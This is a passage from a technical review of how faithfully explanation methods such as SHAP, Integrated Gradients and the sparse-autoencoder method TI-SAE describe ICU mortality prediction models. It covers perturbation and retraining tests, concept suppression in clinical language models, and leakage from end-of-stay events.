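A record showing a creatinine of 1.1, very high urea and no urine for a day would be off-manifold, meaning that it falls outside the combinations found in real data. The model has had little or no training on such records, so a large change in its prediction may only reflect the odd combination.

Random replacement values can have the same effect, because a heart rate that changes randomly from hour to hour would not resemble any real patient's. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used random values in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* to test explanations of mortality predictions for stroke patients.

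Deleting data is less drastic for hospital records than for photographs, because hospital records already have many gaps. But it can still produce a very unusual record, such as one showing a patient with failing kidneys and no creatinine test for two days.

Removing measurements at random roughly checks how much the disturbance itself matters. Yeo and colleagues found an AOPC between 0.002 and 0.012 for random removal when they deleted measurements or replaced them with the nearest value. Every explanation method they tested scored higher, which is fairly reassuring. However, random removal mostly removes frequent measurements such as heart rate, while an explanation may select all of a patient's rare blood tests and leave a much stranger record. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of measurements from the same variables, but at random hours.

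Median replacement also changes some patients' records more than others. It makes a very sick patient look healthier but hardly changes the record of a patient whose readings are all typical. Comprehensiveness is therefore close to zero for the typical patient, however good the explanation is. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines differences of this kind between predicted classes. These differences are another reason to report results for deaths and survivors separately.

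### Fourteen explanation methods on two patients

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) examined explanations of a model that estimates, every five minutes, whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. The model takes 231 variables over seven days as input, or 465,696 pairs of variable and time, and has an AUROC of 0.972. They applied 14 explanation methods to its predictions for two patients and judged the resulting heatmaps by eye.

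During circulatory failure, each patient's heatmaps from gradient, SHAP and removal-based methods changed considerably between two consecutive time steps, although a patient's condition should rarely change much in five minutes. Gradient and SHAP methods also assigned almost all the importance to the current time step and very little to the hours before it. Each of the 2,016 predictions had its own map, and there was no clear way to combine the maps into one account of how the failure developed.

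Some methods designed for time series had a different problem, with importance scores that jumped abruptly over time. Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn a mask over the record, such as DynaMask and ExtremalMask. These gave smoother maps, and their scores rose before the failure began.

The study is a useful warning about how hard such maps are to read, but weak evidence about faithfulness, because nobody removed the highlighted measurements to see whether the prediction changed. A jumpy map may correctly describe a jumpy model, and DynaMask's maps are smooth partly because its training rewards smoothness. In the cumulative test by Jang and colleagues, both favoured mask methods scored lower than Integrated Gradients. The choice of time steps is also odd, because the prediction task excludes patients already in circulatory failure, so the model may not have been trained on such moments.

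One of their observations does point to a definite error, because maps from removal-based methods gave nonzero scores to measurements taken after the prediction. The model can't use later data by design, so removing a later measurement can't change an earlier prediction, and that measurement's score should be exactly zero. The error probably arose because the software mixed predictions from different times. Anyone who uses these methods on hourly data can check for it.

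### Retraining after removal

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test described earlier for images, is the usual remedy for off-manifold records. It trains a new model on records with the same gaps, so the test records resemble the ones the model has trained on. Sarpong and Commey also describe the reverse, KAR (keep and retrain), which keeps only the top-scored inputs.

Wang and colleagues used both ideas on irregular intensive care data. For each patient, they kept the half of the inputs with the highest scores, the half with the lowest, or a random half, and trained new models from scratch. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death in hospital for their own model and for RETAIN, an older model that uses attention weights as its explanation.

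| Inputs kept | GARLIC | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.864 | 0.831 |
| Highest-scored half | 0.856 | 0.770 |
| Random half | 0.747 | 0.729 |
| Lowest-scored half | 0.711 | 0.762 |

GARLIC's results are in the expected order. For RETAIN, the supposedly least important half did better than a random half and almost as well as the most important half. The random results varied by several points between runs, so chance may partly explain this, but the same reversal appeared in sepsis prediction for all three older models in the study. RETAIN still passed the paper's statistical test for the expected order (p = 0.013), because that test checks for an overall trend and can be passed even if some results are out of order.

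One explanation is that the low-scored half contains other measurements with much the same information (redundancy). Another is that a new model that can see which values are missing could learn to infer the original model's prediction from the pattern of gaps (encoding), which it couldn't do if the gaps were random. Wang and colleagues don't separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by training a model on the pattern of gaps alone.

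A more basic flaw, shared with retraining without a concept, is that the retraining test measures the data more than the original model. Jang and colleagues make a similar objection to any test based on accuracy. If a model relies on a misleading pattern, removing that pattern can improve its accuracy, even though the explanation was right to highlight it. Conversely, someone could rank measurements by how well they predict death in the training data, without running the model. That ranking would probably do very well in a retraining test, and it would be the same for every model trained on those data.

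## Do concept explanations track the model better than post-hoc attribution?

Most published explanations of intensive care models are post-hoc rankings of raw variables. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis and found explanations in 64, with SHAP the most common method. The rankings usually averaged over all patients, so they show which variables most influence a model's predictions overall but not why one patient's predicted risk is high.

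Kumar and colleagues offer organ concepts as a less noisy alternative to post-hoc attribution. If they are right, concept explanations should predict the model's response to changes in the record better than SHAP or Integrated Gradients do. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this, but neither includes the SOFA relevance scores.

### Older comparisons

*Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022) used SHAP to explain four mortality models trained on the eICU data. The models had similar AUROCs, from 0.816 to 0.871, but their SHAP explanations differed on individual variables. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C, SHAP ranked the fever as the second-strongest contributor to predicted survival in two of the models. Those models may have predicted a lower risk of death because of the fever,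 or SHAP may have misdescribed them. Changing the temperature in the record and rerunning the models would have helped to settle this, but the study didn't include such a test.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) tested explanations in *MIMIC-IF* using ROAR (remove and retrain). Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 stays. One of the five networks, IMV-LSTM, produces its own importance scores through attention, so they could compare a built-in explanation with post-hoc ones on the same model. They plotted the retrained model's AUPRC as they removed more of the top-scored values, then calculated the area under that curve. A lower area indicates a better explanation.

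Random removal scored 0.669, the built-in attention 0.533 and Integrated Gradients 0.465. ArchDetect, which puts one value at a time into a blank record and measures the response, had the best (lowest) score, 0.382. Five post-hoc methods beat the built-in scores, but Shapley sampling, a general way of estimating SHAP values, did no better than random removal, at 0.668. These results are a reason not to assume that built-in scores are better, but attention over raw variables is not a concept explanation, and ROAR measures the data more than the original model.

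Meng and colleagues also see it as a strength of ArchDetect that its top 50 features overlapped heavily between networks, because they assume there is one true set of important features. But equally accurate models can use different variables, and faithful explanations of those models should then differ.

### Six post-hoc methods on three tasks

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues published a broader comparison on MIMIC-IV. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results. For each task they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer) and a Transformer, which relies on attention. They explained about 1,000 random samples for each of the nine model-task pairs.

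Besides SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, they tested three methods that are new here. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference record back through the network in a single pass. GIM adjusts gradients to account for how attention layers can compensate for a disturbance. Chefer weights a model's attention by the gradients of the prediction, so an hour that gets a lot of attention scores low if that attention barely affects the output. Chefer requires attention layers, so it works for only six of the nine pairs.

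The table shows how often each method had the better combined score for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Fan and colleagues estimated the running times for SHAP and LIME, and the other two times follow from the relative speeds they report.

| Method | Beat random scores | Beat Integrated Gradients | Time for all 137,778 mortality samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | about 3 hours |
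| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 41–47 hours |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 300 hours |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | – |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 64 hours |

Fan and colleagues recommend gradient-weighted attention as the most faithful and efficient method, and Integrated Gradients for models without attention. They advise against using SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models. They also suggest adding attention layers to make models easier to explain, because StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet. On mortality, StageAttn's AUPRC was 0.696 and StageNet's was 0.687. On ketoacidosis, the two had nearly the same AUPRC, but StageAttn's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, was 0.057, compared with 0.168 for StageNet. The choice of alarm threshold might explain that gap.

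The evidence that Integrated Gradients beats LIME is strong, because it won all nine comparisons. Chefer won four of its six comparisons with Integrated Gradients, which is only weak evidence that it is better. A fair coin would produce at least four wins out of six about a third of the time, and the six comparisons aren't independent because they share tasks and data. Win counts also don't show how large each win was, and the scores appear only in charts.

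SHAP's running time of 300 hours for 137,778 samples is about eight seconds each, which matters for research on whole populations but hardly at the bedside. LIME may also have been at a disadvantage because it used only 200 altered copies of each record, too few to estimate separate weights for hundreds of measurements.

None of the six methods explains a prediction through concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts help. Its results do suggest a post-hoc method to compare them with. For the ICU mortality model by Kumar and colleagues, Integrated Gradients is the strongest candidate, because the Chefer method needs attention layers and the model's published design has none.

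### How TI-SAE finds concepts in a finished model

Yeo and colleagues do compare concepts with post-hoc attribution. Their method, the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE), finds concepts inside an already trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent another network's internal activity using a few features from a large dictionary. Yeo and colleagues did not specify the concepts in advance, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose their six organ systems before training.

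TI-SAE works on 48-hour records with up to 135 variables. The trained model converts each measurement into a vector, a list of 64 to 128 numbers, and TI-SAE arranges these vectors in a grid of hours and variables. Its dictionary has 1,280 concepts, each of which reads from at most five variables. The activity of concept k at hour t is

activityₖ(t) = max(0, Σᵥ wₖᵥ (hₜᵥ · dₖ) + bₖ)

where hₜᵥ is the model's vector for variable v at that hour, wₖᵥ is the variable's weight in the concept, dₖ is the pattern that the concept looks for and bₖ is a constant. Each concept also has four bell-shaped time windows, the "islands" in the name, which mark when it is active. TI-SAE learns to reconstruct the whole grid from just 128 of the 5,120 possible windows per patient.

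A separate network, the selector, then scores the windows by how much they matter to a particular patient's prediction. Finally, a language model names each concept based on its three main variables, its association with death and some example patients. One concept, which combines urea, creatinine and urine output, is named "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (very low urine output). The odds of death were about five times as high in patients with this concept active as in other patients.

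One less clear-cut concept supposedly represents stable blood pressure but gives 18% of its weight to NT-proBNP, a marker of heart strain that nobody had measured in any of the example patients. Yeo and colleagues point out that the model may infer something about unmeasured variables from the rest of the record, but the record can't confirm such an inference.

### Results on five models

Yeo and colleagues trained five models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. They converted TI-SAE's concept scores into scores for measurements so they could run the same removal test on every method. The table shows AOPC when they replaced removed measurements with the patient's nearest value. TSR is a gradient method that rescales its scores for time series. The last column shows which method agreed best with SOFA.

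| Model | TI-SAE | Integrated Gradients | TSR | Random | Best agreement with SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.002 | TI-SAE |
| Discrete, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.003 | WinIT |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.002 | TSR |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.006 | TSR |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.007 | WinIT |

The discrete model sorts measured values into bins before processing them. Removing TI-SAE's top-scored measurements changed this model's predicted probability by 8.6 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for Integrated Gradients. TI-SAE also led on three other models, although its lead on BAT is small relative to the uncertainty.

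TI-SAE's lead depends heavily on what replaces the measurements. When Yeo and colleagues deleted the measurements, TI-SAE came first on only two of the five models. When they substituted the population median, it came first on only one, by 0.099 to 0.098. Integrated Gradients had some advantage in the median test because it used the median as its reference when calculating scores.

Other results favor TI-SAE more clearly. Yeo and colleagues applied the discrete mortality model, dictionary and selector from MIMIC-III to later MIMIC-IV patients without retraining. TI-SAE's AOPC fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. They also found that switching off the 26 highest-ranked of a patient's 64 selected concepts inside the network changed the predicted risk by 17.0 points, compared with 9.9 points for 26 chosen at random from the 64.

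The concepts in the dictionary are fairly stable between training runs, but how strongly they are active in each patient is less so. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure from different random starts, 77% of matched concepts shared at least two of their three main variables. Matched concepts' activation strengths in the same patients had a correlation of only 0.41.

TI-SAE failed on STraTS, where its AOPC of 0.016 was less than a quarter of TSR's. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to STraTS repeatedly averaging each layer's input and output, which blurs the differences between measurements that TI-SAE needs to tell concepts apart. After they replaced this step and retrained the mortality model, TI-SAE's AOPC rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 for Integrated Gradients and 0.050 for TSR.

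Checking only how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activity would not have revealed this failure. The similarity between original and reconstructed activity was 0.87 on both STraTS and BAT, even though TI-SAE came first on BAT.

The printed STraTS average for Dynamask also looks wrong. It is 0.034, but the six results it summarizes average about 0.09. If 0.09 is right, Dynamask would be the strongest competing method on STraTS and would depend less on the choice of replacement than the printed average suggests.

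### The most plausible ranking is often not the most faithful

To measure agreement with SOFA, Yeo and colleagues gave measurements the severity score of the organ they describe. They then calculated an AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a measurement with a nonzero score above one with a score of zero.

The method that agreed best with SOFA had the highest AOPC on only one of the five models. On the pretrained discrete model, WinIT, which measures the effect of removing a variable over several hours, had the best agreement at 0.611, but its AOPC was 0.030, less than half of TI-SAE's. Agreement was weak everywhere, with a best average of 0.625, where 0.5 is chance.

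Agreement and AOPC diverged when the discrete model predicted long stays in MIMIC-IV. TI-SAE had an agreement of 0.312, so it mostly ranked normal readings above abnormal ones, but its AOPC of 0.032 was within 0.003 of the best result. Such a ranking can be faithful if the normal readings strongly lower the prediction.

Readable concepts are a sensible goal for a display, but Yeo and colleagues gave up some faithfulness to get them when they designed TI-SAE. In the pretrained model, they read the concepts from a layer with an AOPC of 0.091 on mortality rather than an earlier one with 0.216, because the earlier layer's agreement with SOFA was close to chance on several tasks. They also encourage each concept to draw its variables from a single organ group. Without this constraint, AOPC on the discrete mortality model rose from 0.149 to 0.184, but the share of concepts with at least two main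 variables from the same group fell from 91.9% to 36.9%.

### A selector trained for the test

The selector learns from two losses that closely resemble the removal test:

keep loss = (z_keep − z)²

drop loss = max(0, 0.5 − d × (z_full − z_drop))

Here z is the original model's score before the sigmoid, z_keep is the score from the selected concepts alone, z_drop is the score without them, and z_full is the score from the full set. The sign d is +1 if the model predicts the outcome and −1 if it doesn't. The keep loss trains for something like good sufficiency and the drop loss for something like high comprehensiveness, while Integrated Gradients has no comparable training.

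This training accounts for much of TI-SAE's success. When Yeo and colleagues ranked the concepts by their activity instead of using the selector, AOPC on the discrete model fell from 0.086 to 0.037. Without the selector, TI-SAE did worse than Integrated Gradients on all five models.

The selector has an advantage over methods that weren't trained on nearly the same objective as the test. But the comparison isn't circular in the way that dropping a term from a sum is, because the selector trains on concepts inside the network, while the test changes measurements in other patients' records. The drop loss also has only a tenth of the keep loss's weight, and it stops rewarding the selector once the score has moved by 0.5. Training for the test doesn't guarantee success either, since Dynamask also optimizes its masks by altering the record, and it did poorly on most models.

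Integrated Gradients was also at a disadvantage because Yeo and colleagues ranked its scores by absolute size, which lets opposite effects cancel, as in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. The drop loss, by contrast, trains the selector to find effects in one direction. Ranking the Integrated Gradients scores by their support for the prediction might therefore narrow TI-SAE's lead.

Yeo and colleagues tested what the dictionary adds by training a selector with the same losses directly on the discrete mortality model's internal activity. The selector reached an AOPC of 0.038, compared with 0.149 for TI-SAE. They take this as evidence that the dictionary itself contributes. But Integrated Gradients, which needs no training, scored 0.086 on the same model and task, so the selector may have trained badly. TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask are also learned methods and would have been closer comparisons,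 but the main evaluation leaves them out because the researchers couldn't get them to work on such sparse records.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector reached an AOPC of 0.155, about the same as TI-SAE. Its features had no time windows or fixed variables, and the language model gave them contradictory labels, describing the same patient as having both "stable vital signs" and low blood pressure that required drugs. A high AOPC evidently doesn't require concepts that a doctor could understand. TI-SAE's lead shows that a readable dictionary can score well, but it is weak evidence that clinical concepts make explanations more faithful.

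### What clinicians preferred, and why

Yeo and colleagues asked four experienced hospital clinicians to rate 30 of the concept labels from 1 to 5. The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, although they often disagreed about individual labels. Because the clinicians were given the same variables and example patients as the language model, their ratings show whether a label fits that evidence, not whether the mortality model used the concept.

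In a second study, the clinicians compared two explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote one from TI-SAE's concepts and the other from the measurements Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The table shows the majority preference.

| Question | TI-SAE | Integrated Gradients | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which explains through clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
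| Which better reflects the analysis behind it? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The last question comes closest to measuring faithfulness, and the result was a tie. It tests only whether the text matches the scores, since the clinicians couldn't see whether the scores matched the model. Agreement among the four clinicians on individual patients was close to chance for the first and last questions.

TI-SAE's advantage on the first question came largely from the concept labels. Yeo and colleagues tested this using a second language model as the judge. With labels, the judge preferred TI-SAE in 33 cases and Integrated Gradients in 15. Without them, the result was 24 to 23. When the model writing the explanations could first group the Integrated Gradients measurements into its own concepts, Integrated Gradients won 39 to 11.

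The removal test gives the same result whatever the concepts are called, so the labels can't have improved the AOPC. The labels made the explanations easier to read, and a language model could do the same for a list of raw measurements.

### The missing comparison for the SOFA scores

Nobody appears to have directly compared the SOFA relevance scores with post-hoc attribution in a published study. Kumar and colleagues argue for concepts over raw variables but don't run SHAP or Integrated Gradients on their model. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) offers a useful template, although it isn't about mortality. Its classifier divides a time series into patches and assigns each patch to a mixture of concepts. The researchers freeze the classifier and rank the patches by the classifier's own scores, by GradientSHAP and by two learned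 methods. They then replace the top-ranked patches step by step and measure how quickly accuracy falls, with random and reversed rankings as controls. They also vary what they replace the patches with.

Every explanation describes the same frozen model. This matters because comparing the ICU model's relevance scores with SHAP scores for another network would mix differences between explanations with differences between models.

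For the ICU model, a researcher could replace all of one organ's measurements from the past day with values typical of a healthy organ, rerun the whole network and record how far the pre-sigmoid score falls. The researcher would repeat this for each of the six organs, then test how well each explanation predicts the six falls for each patient. The explanations tested should include α, the contribution αc, the concept value c alone and Integrated Gradients.

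Integrated Gradients gives a score for every variable at every hour, so the researcher must first add these up by organ:

organ scoreⱼ = Σᵥ mⱼᵥ Σₜ aᵥₜ

Here aᵥₜ is the score of variable v at hour t, and mⱼᵥ is the share of that variable assigned to organ j. Each variable's shares should add up to 1. In the four-measurement model from the previous section, the woman's creatinine adds 1.5, her oxygen ratio 0.8 and her consciousness 0.3, while her lactate subtracts 0.6, for a total of 2.0. Lactate reflects both circulation and metabolism. Assigning half of its score to each keeps the total at 2.0, but counting the full score in both would reduce the total to 1.4.

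Yeo and colleagues offer one possible way to map variables to organ systems. They sort their 135 variables into ten groups, with 24 variables in two groups each. Six of the groups match the SOFA organ systems, but 65 variables, including sodium, glucose, hemoglobin and temperature, belong to none of these six. The comparison therefore needs a seventh group for everything else, which would also hold age and diagnosis. The SOFA display has no such group, so any effect of these variables appears under an organ's name.

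The researcher should add the scores with their signs. Adding absolute values would favor organs with many variables. In this map the circulation has 27 variables and clotting has 7, so noise alone would make the circulation look about four times as important as clotting.

The method's scores must also be meaningful when added, as those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that LIME scores don't sum to the difference from the reference prediction, so an organ total from LIME has no fixed meaning in units of risk. For SHAP, it would be simpler to treat each of the seven groups as a single input. Seven groups have only 128 possible combinations, so the researcher could calculate the values exactly, without the long running times that Fan and colleagues report.

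Integrated Gradients needs a carefully chosen reference record. In the first worked example, the woman's score fell by 0.40 when her kidneys recovered. If the reference were her own record with healthy kidneys, the kidney total would be exactly 0.40 by arithmetic, so it would only restate the test result. A record with all organs healthy avoids this and still matches the meaning of c = 0. The researcher should also repeat the test with replacement values that no method used to calculate its scores.

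Post-hoc attribution has one advantage on this test that isn't an artifact, which is that it follows a measurement's effect through both the relevance network and the concept network, while αc holds the relevance scores fixed. If those scores barely change when an organ recovers, and each organ forecast depends mainly on that organ's own measurements, the two explanations should nearly agree. Doctors could then use the simpler display and lose little. If the relevance scores change a lot, the organ totals from Integrated Gradients will probably predict the model's behavior better than αc does.

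## What do changes made to concepts inside the network show?

The effect of dropping a concept from the last layer of the ICU mortality model can be calculated in advance, because only a sum and a sigmoid follow. Changing an earlier layer is more informative, because the later layers have to process the altered activity and no simple formula gives their response. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, like the one Yeo and colleagues built for TI-SAE, to find concepts in a trained network. They then suppress or amplify a concept, run the remaining layers, and record how the prediction changes.

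The LSTM's output is a natural place to run this test in the ICU model, because it feeds both the concept network and the relevance network. Suppressing a kidney feature there could change the kidney value and all six relevance scores at once. If the predicted risk then fell by about as much as the displayed kidney contribution implies, that would be evidence that the display reflects what the model uses. Kumar and colleagues don't report such a test, so the evidence comes from other models.

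### Finding, scoring and suppressing a feature

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, studied language models that use discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to predict death outside hospital within 30 days. Of the 49,832 notes, about 3.7% preceded such a death. Their method has four steps:

1. **Find the features.** At a chosen layer, the model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder learns 8,192 directions and approximates each list as a combination of 64 of them. Each direction, w, is a feature, and its activation, z, measures how strongly it is present.
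2. **Name them.** A separate language model receives the ten passages that activate a feature most, describes what they have in common, and judges whether the feature relates to mortality.
3. **Score them for one patient.** The attribution is A = Σ z(g · w), summed over the words in the note. Here g is the slope of the model's score, before the sigmoid, with respect to h.
4. **Suppress a feature.** Subtracting zw from h removes the feature's contribution, and the later layers run on what remains. Adding a multiple of w amplifies the feature instead.

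Suppose a word were represented by only two numbers, h = (2.0, 1.0), and a palliative care feature had direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1.5. Suppressing the feature would change h to (1.1, −0.2). If the score's slopes with respect to the two numbers were 0.2 and 0.1, the attribution would be 1.5 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.30. The actual fall in the score might be 0.22, because the slopes can change between the old and new values of h.

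Mu and Chen checked this shortcut on 30 notes by suppressing about 180 features in each, one at a time. The average rank correlation between attributions and measured effects was 0.976. The attributions were less accurate for the sizes of the effects, with an average relative error of 38%.

This is much better evidence than the correlation reported for dropping a built-in concept, and it shows that the attributions rank features well by the effect of removing them from the trained model. But the main concept results come from layer 11, near the top of the network, where little computation remains and a linear approximation should do well.

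### Which concepts pushed towards death

The table shows some of the average attributions at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, one of the two models. Mu and Chen averaged over notes in which each feature was active and combined results from three kinds of autoencoder. COPD stands for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

| Feature name | Average attribution | Example of text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
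| Soft abdomen | +0.21 | A normal abdominal examination |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | A second round of palliative chemotherapy |
| COPD exacerbation | +0.15 | Advice to watch for fever and worsening pain |
| Acute kidney failure | +0.02 | – |
| Walks independently | −0.29 | "Activity status: ambulatory - independent" |

An attribution of +0.18 means the odds of death are about 20% higher than without the feature, and −0.29 means they are about 25% lower. Palliative care and independent walking are plausible signs of a patient's prospects. But staff decide who receives palliative care, and they may already expect the patient to die, so the model's prediction could reflect their judgement, as it would in a model that relies on the frequency of blood tests.

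The other feature names are less convincing. A soft abdomen is a normal finding, so it is odd that this feature raises the predicted risk more than the palliative care feature does. The "COPD exacerbation" feature responds to general warnings about worsening symptoms, and its fuller description doesn't mention the lungs.

Mu and Chen present their main table as a list of the highest-magnitude attributions, but it includes acute kidney failure (+0.02) and leaves out soft abdomen, anxiety (+0.13) and clinical improvement (+0.09), all of which appear in the appendix. The main table therefore makes the model look more medically sensible than the full results do.

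### Suppressing mortality concepts and artifacts

Some features, which Mu and Chen call artifacts, respond to line breaks, tick boxes or the placeholders that replace patients' names. In one experiment, Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artifact features and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Blocking artifact features improved AUPRC and F1, while blocking mortality-related features lowered both.

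However, they blocked the features during fine-tuning, so the later layers could adapt. Like ROAR, the experiment shows which information helps with the task, not how much a finished model relies on it. The mortality label also covers about 79% of the features at that layer, so the comparison mainly shows that clinical content is more useful than formatting.

Suppressing the full set of artifacts raised the AUROC of one version of ClinicalBERT from 0.832 to 0.858 and its AUPRC from 0.231 to 0.246. Deleting the artifacts from the notes before training gave almost the same results, 0.855 and 0.245. Other versions had mixed results, and each was trained from only one random seed. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that working with internal concepts is useful, although the attributions may still help with auditing.

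### SHAP scores for features in a film-review task

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found much weaker agreement between scores and measured effects. The study used film reviews rather than clinical data, and classified them as positive or negative using features from GPT-2 Small, an older general-purpose language model.

They trained two classifiers on the features, one linear and one a small neural network, and used SHAP and other methods to explain them. Then they amplified each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the explanation scores and the measured effects. Unlike importance, direction takes the sign of the effect into account.

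| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural classifier | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural classifier | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

None of the direction results for SHAP or Integrated Gradients was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the attribution methods agreed moderately or strongly on the neural classifier, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Evidently, two methods can agree on a feature's importance even when neither predicts the effect of changing it.

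Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects on GPT-2, not on the classifiers, so the result doesn't show that SHAP explained the classifiers badly. A classifier can use a feature that doesn't affect which word GPT-2 produces next. The measure of GPT-2's preference was also imperfect. It moved in the expected direction only 70% to 77% of the time when the researchers inserted or deleted a word that clearly expressed an opinion.

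Averaging causes a further problem for direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the reference reviews)

Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between them, including its sign, is mostly chance. This probably explains why the classifier's plain weights predicted direction much better. Scores for individual reviews avoid the averaging, but their correlations with direction were small, though positive, at 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural one among active features.

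*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) helps explain why Mu and Chen got such different results. Suppose two features are always active together but the later layers use only one of them. A classifier trained on the unused feature will predict the output well, even though changing that feature has no effect. Slopes calculated through the model itself, as in the clinical study, correctly give the unused feature a score of zero.

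Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on features from four general language models. When they suppressed single features, slopes through the model predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while linear classifiers did so in 17% to 35%. The classifiers were at a disadvantage because they used only the last word's activity and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. But when the researchers pushed a feature to five times its highest observed activation, the measured effect per unit usually differed from the slope's prediction by more than half.

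### Late events that give the outcome away

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied autoencoders to a model that represents a hospital stay as a sequence of coded events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin. They warn that events near the end of a stay can reveal the outcome. For instance, an order for comfort care often means staff have stopped trying to prolong the patient's life. A model that uses this order may predict death accurately without detecting any organ failure.

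The table shows AUROC for predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-IV from the first 48 hours and from the whole stay.

| Basis of the prediction | First 48 hours | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| The model's original internal activity | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| Simple counts of events | 0.864 | 0.945 |

The autoencoder features score highest on the whole stay but lowest at 48 hours, below even event counts. Their whole-stay score of 0.997 may partly come from an explicit marker of death in the event sequence, because Sainsbury and colleagues mention removing it only for the event counts. But even without the marker, the event counts improve from 0.864 at 48 hours to 0.945 on the whole stay. Some of that improvement is legitimate, since a longer record contains more information about how ill the patient is.

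A 48-hour limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because a patient who dies on the second day may already have a comfort-care order. The limit would also help little with the ICU mortality model, which predicts death within the next 24 hours at every point in the stay. If staff withdraw blood-pressure drugs from a dying patient, the patient's circulation score can improve, because SOFA gives up to four points for these drugs and only one for low pressure without them. Relevance scores labelled with an organ's name could then reflect the withdrawal of treatment, which is the kind of encoding discussed earlier.

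If a prediction depends on a comfort-care order, a faithful explanation should give that order a high score, even though the score wouldn't help a doctor decide whether to treat the patient.

### When suppressing a feature changes little

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether features for a high INR, a sign of slow blood clotting, carry what the model learned about warfarin raising INR. They suppressed these features and had the model generate the rest of the patients' records. In four experiments, the effect stayed within the range they got from suppressing random features. The largest change was −0.140, and the random sets ranged from −0.14 to +0.02.

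A small effect can mean that the model doesn't use the concept, but it can also have other causes, such as reconstruction error. On the outpatient data, the autoencoder reproduced about 90% of the variation in the MIMIC-IV model's activity at the layer it reconstructed least accurately. Replacing the activity with this approximation disturbs the network even if no feature is suppressed. Sainsbury and colleagues made this background noise about 86 times smaller by subtracting only the chosen feature from the original activity, which is algebraically equivalent to Mu and Chen's method. But any part of the concept that the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the network and can still affect the prediction.

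A concept can also be spread over many features. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) amplified a feature for Black identity in two language models that were judging whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Amplifying a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points.

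Suppression had far less effect on realistic tasks. When one model assessed the risk of uterine fibroids, changing only the stated race in a note shifted its score for "yes" relative to "no" by 0.51, before conversion to probabilities. Suppressing all nine features that the researchers had linked to race reduced this gap by only 0.05. In three of five tests, suppression didn't affect the gap at all. The model clearly used race in the fibroids task, so the information must have reached the answer other than through those nine features. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that it may be mixed in with clinical concepts.

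Amplification and suppression test different things. A large effect from amplification shows that a feature can change the prediction, though perhaps at a strength that no real patient's record would produce. Suppression shows how much the prediction changes without the feature, but other features may make up for its absence. Suppressing related features together helps only if the researcher finds all of them.

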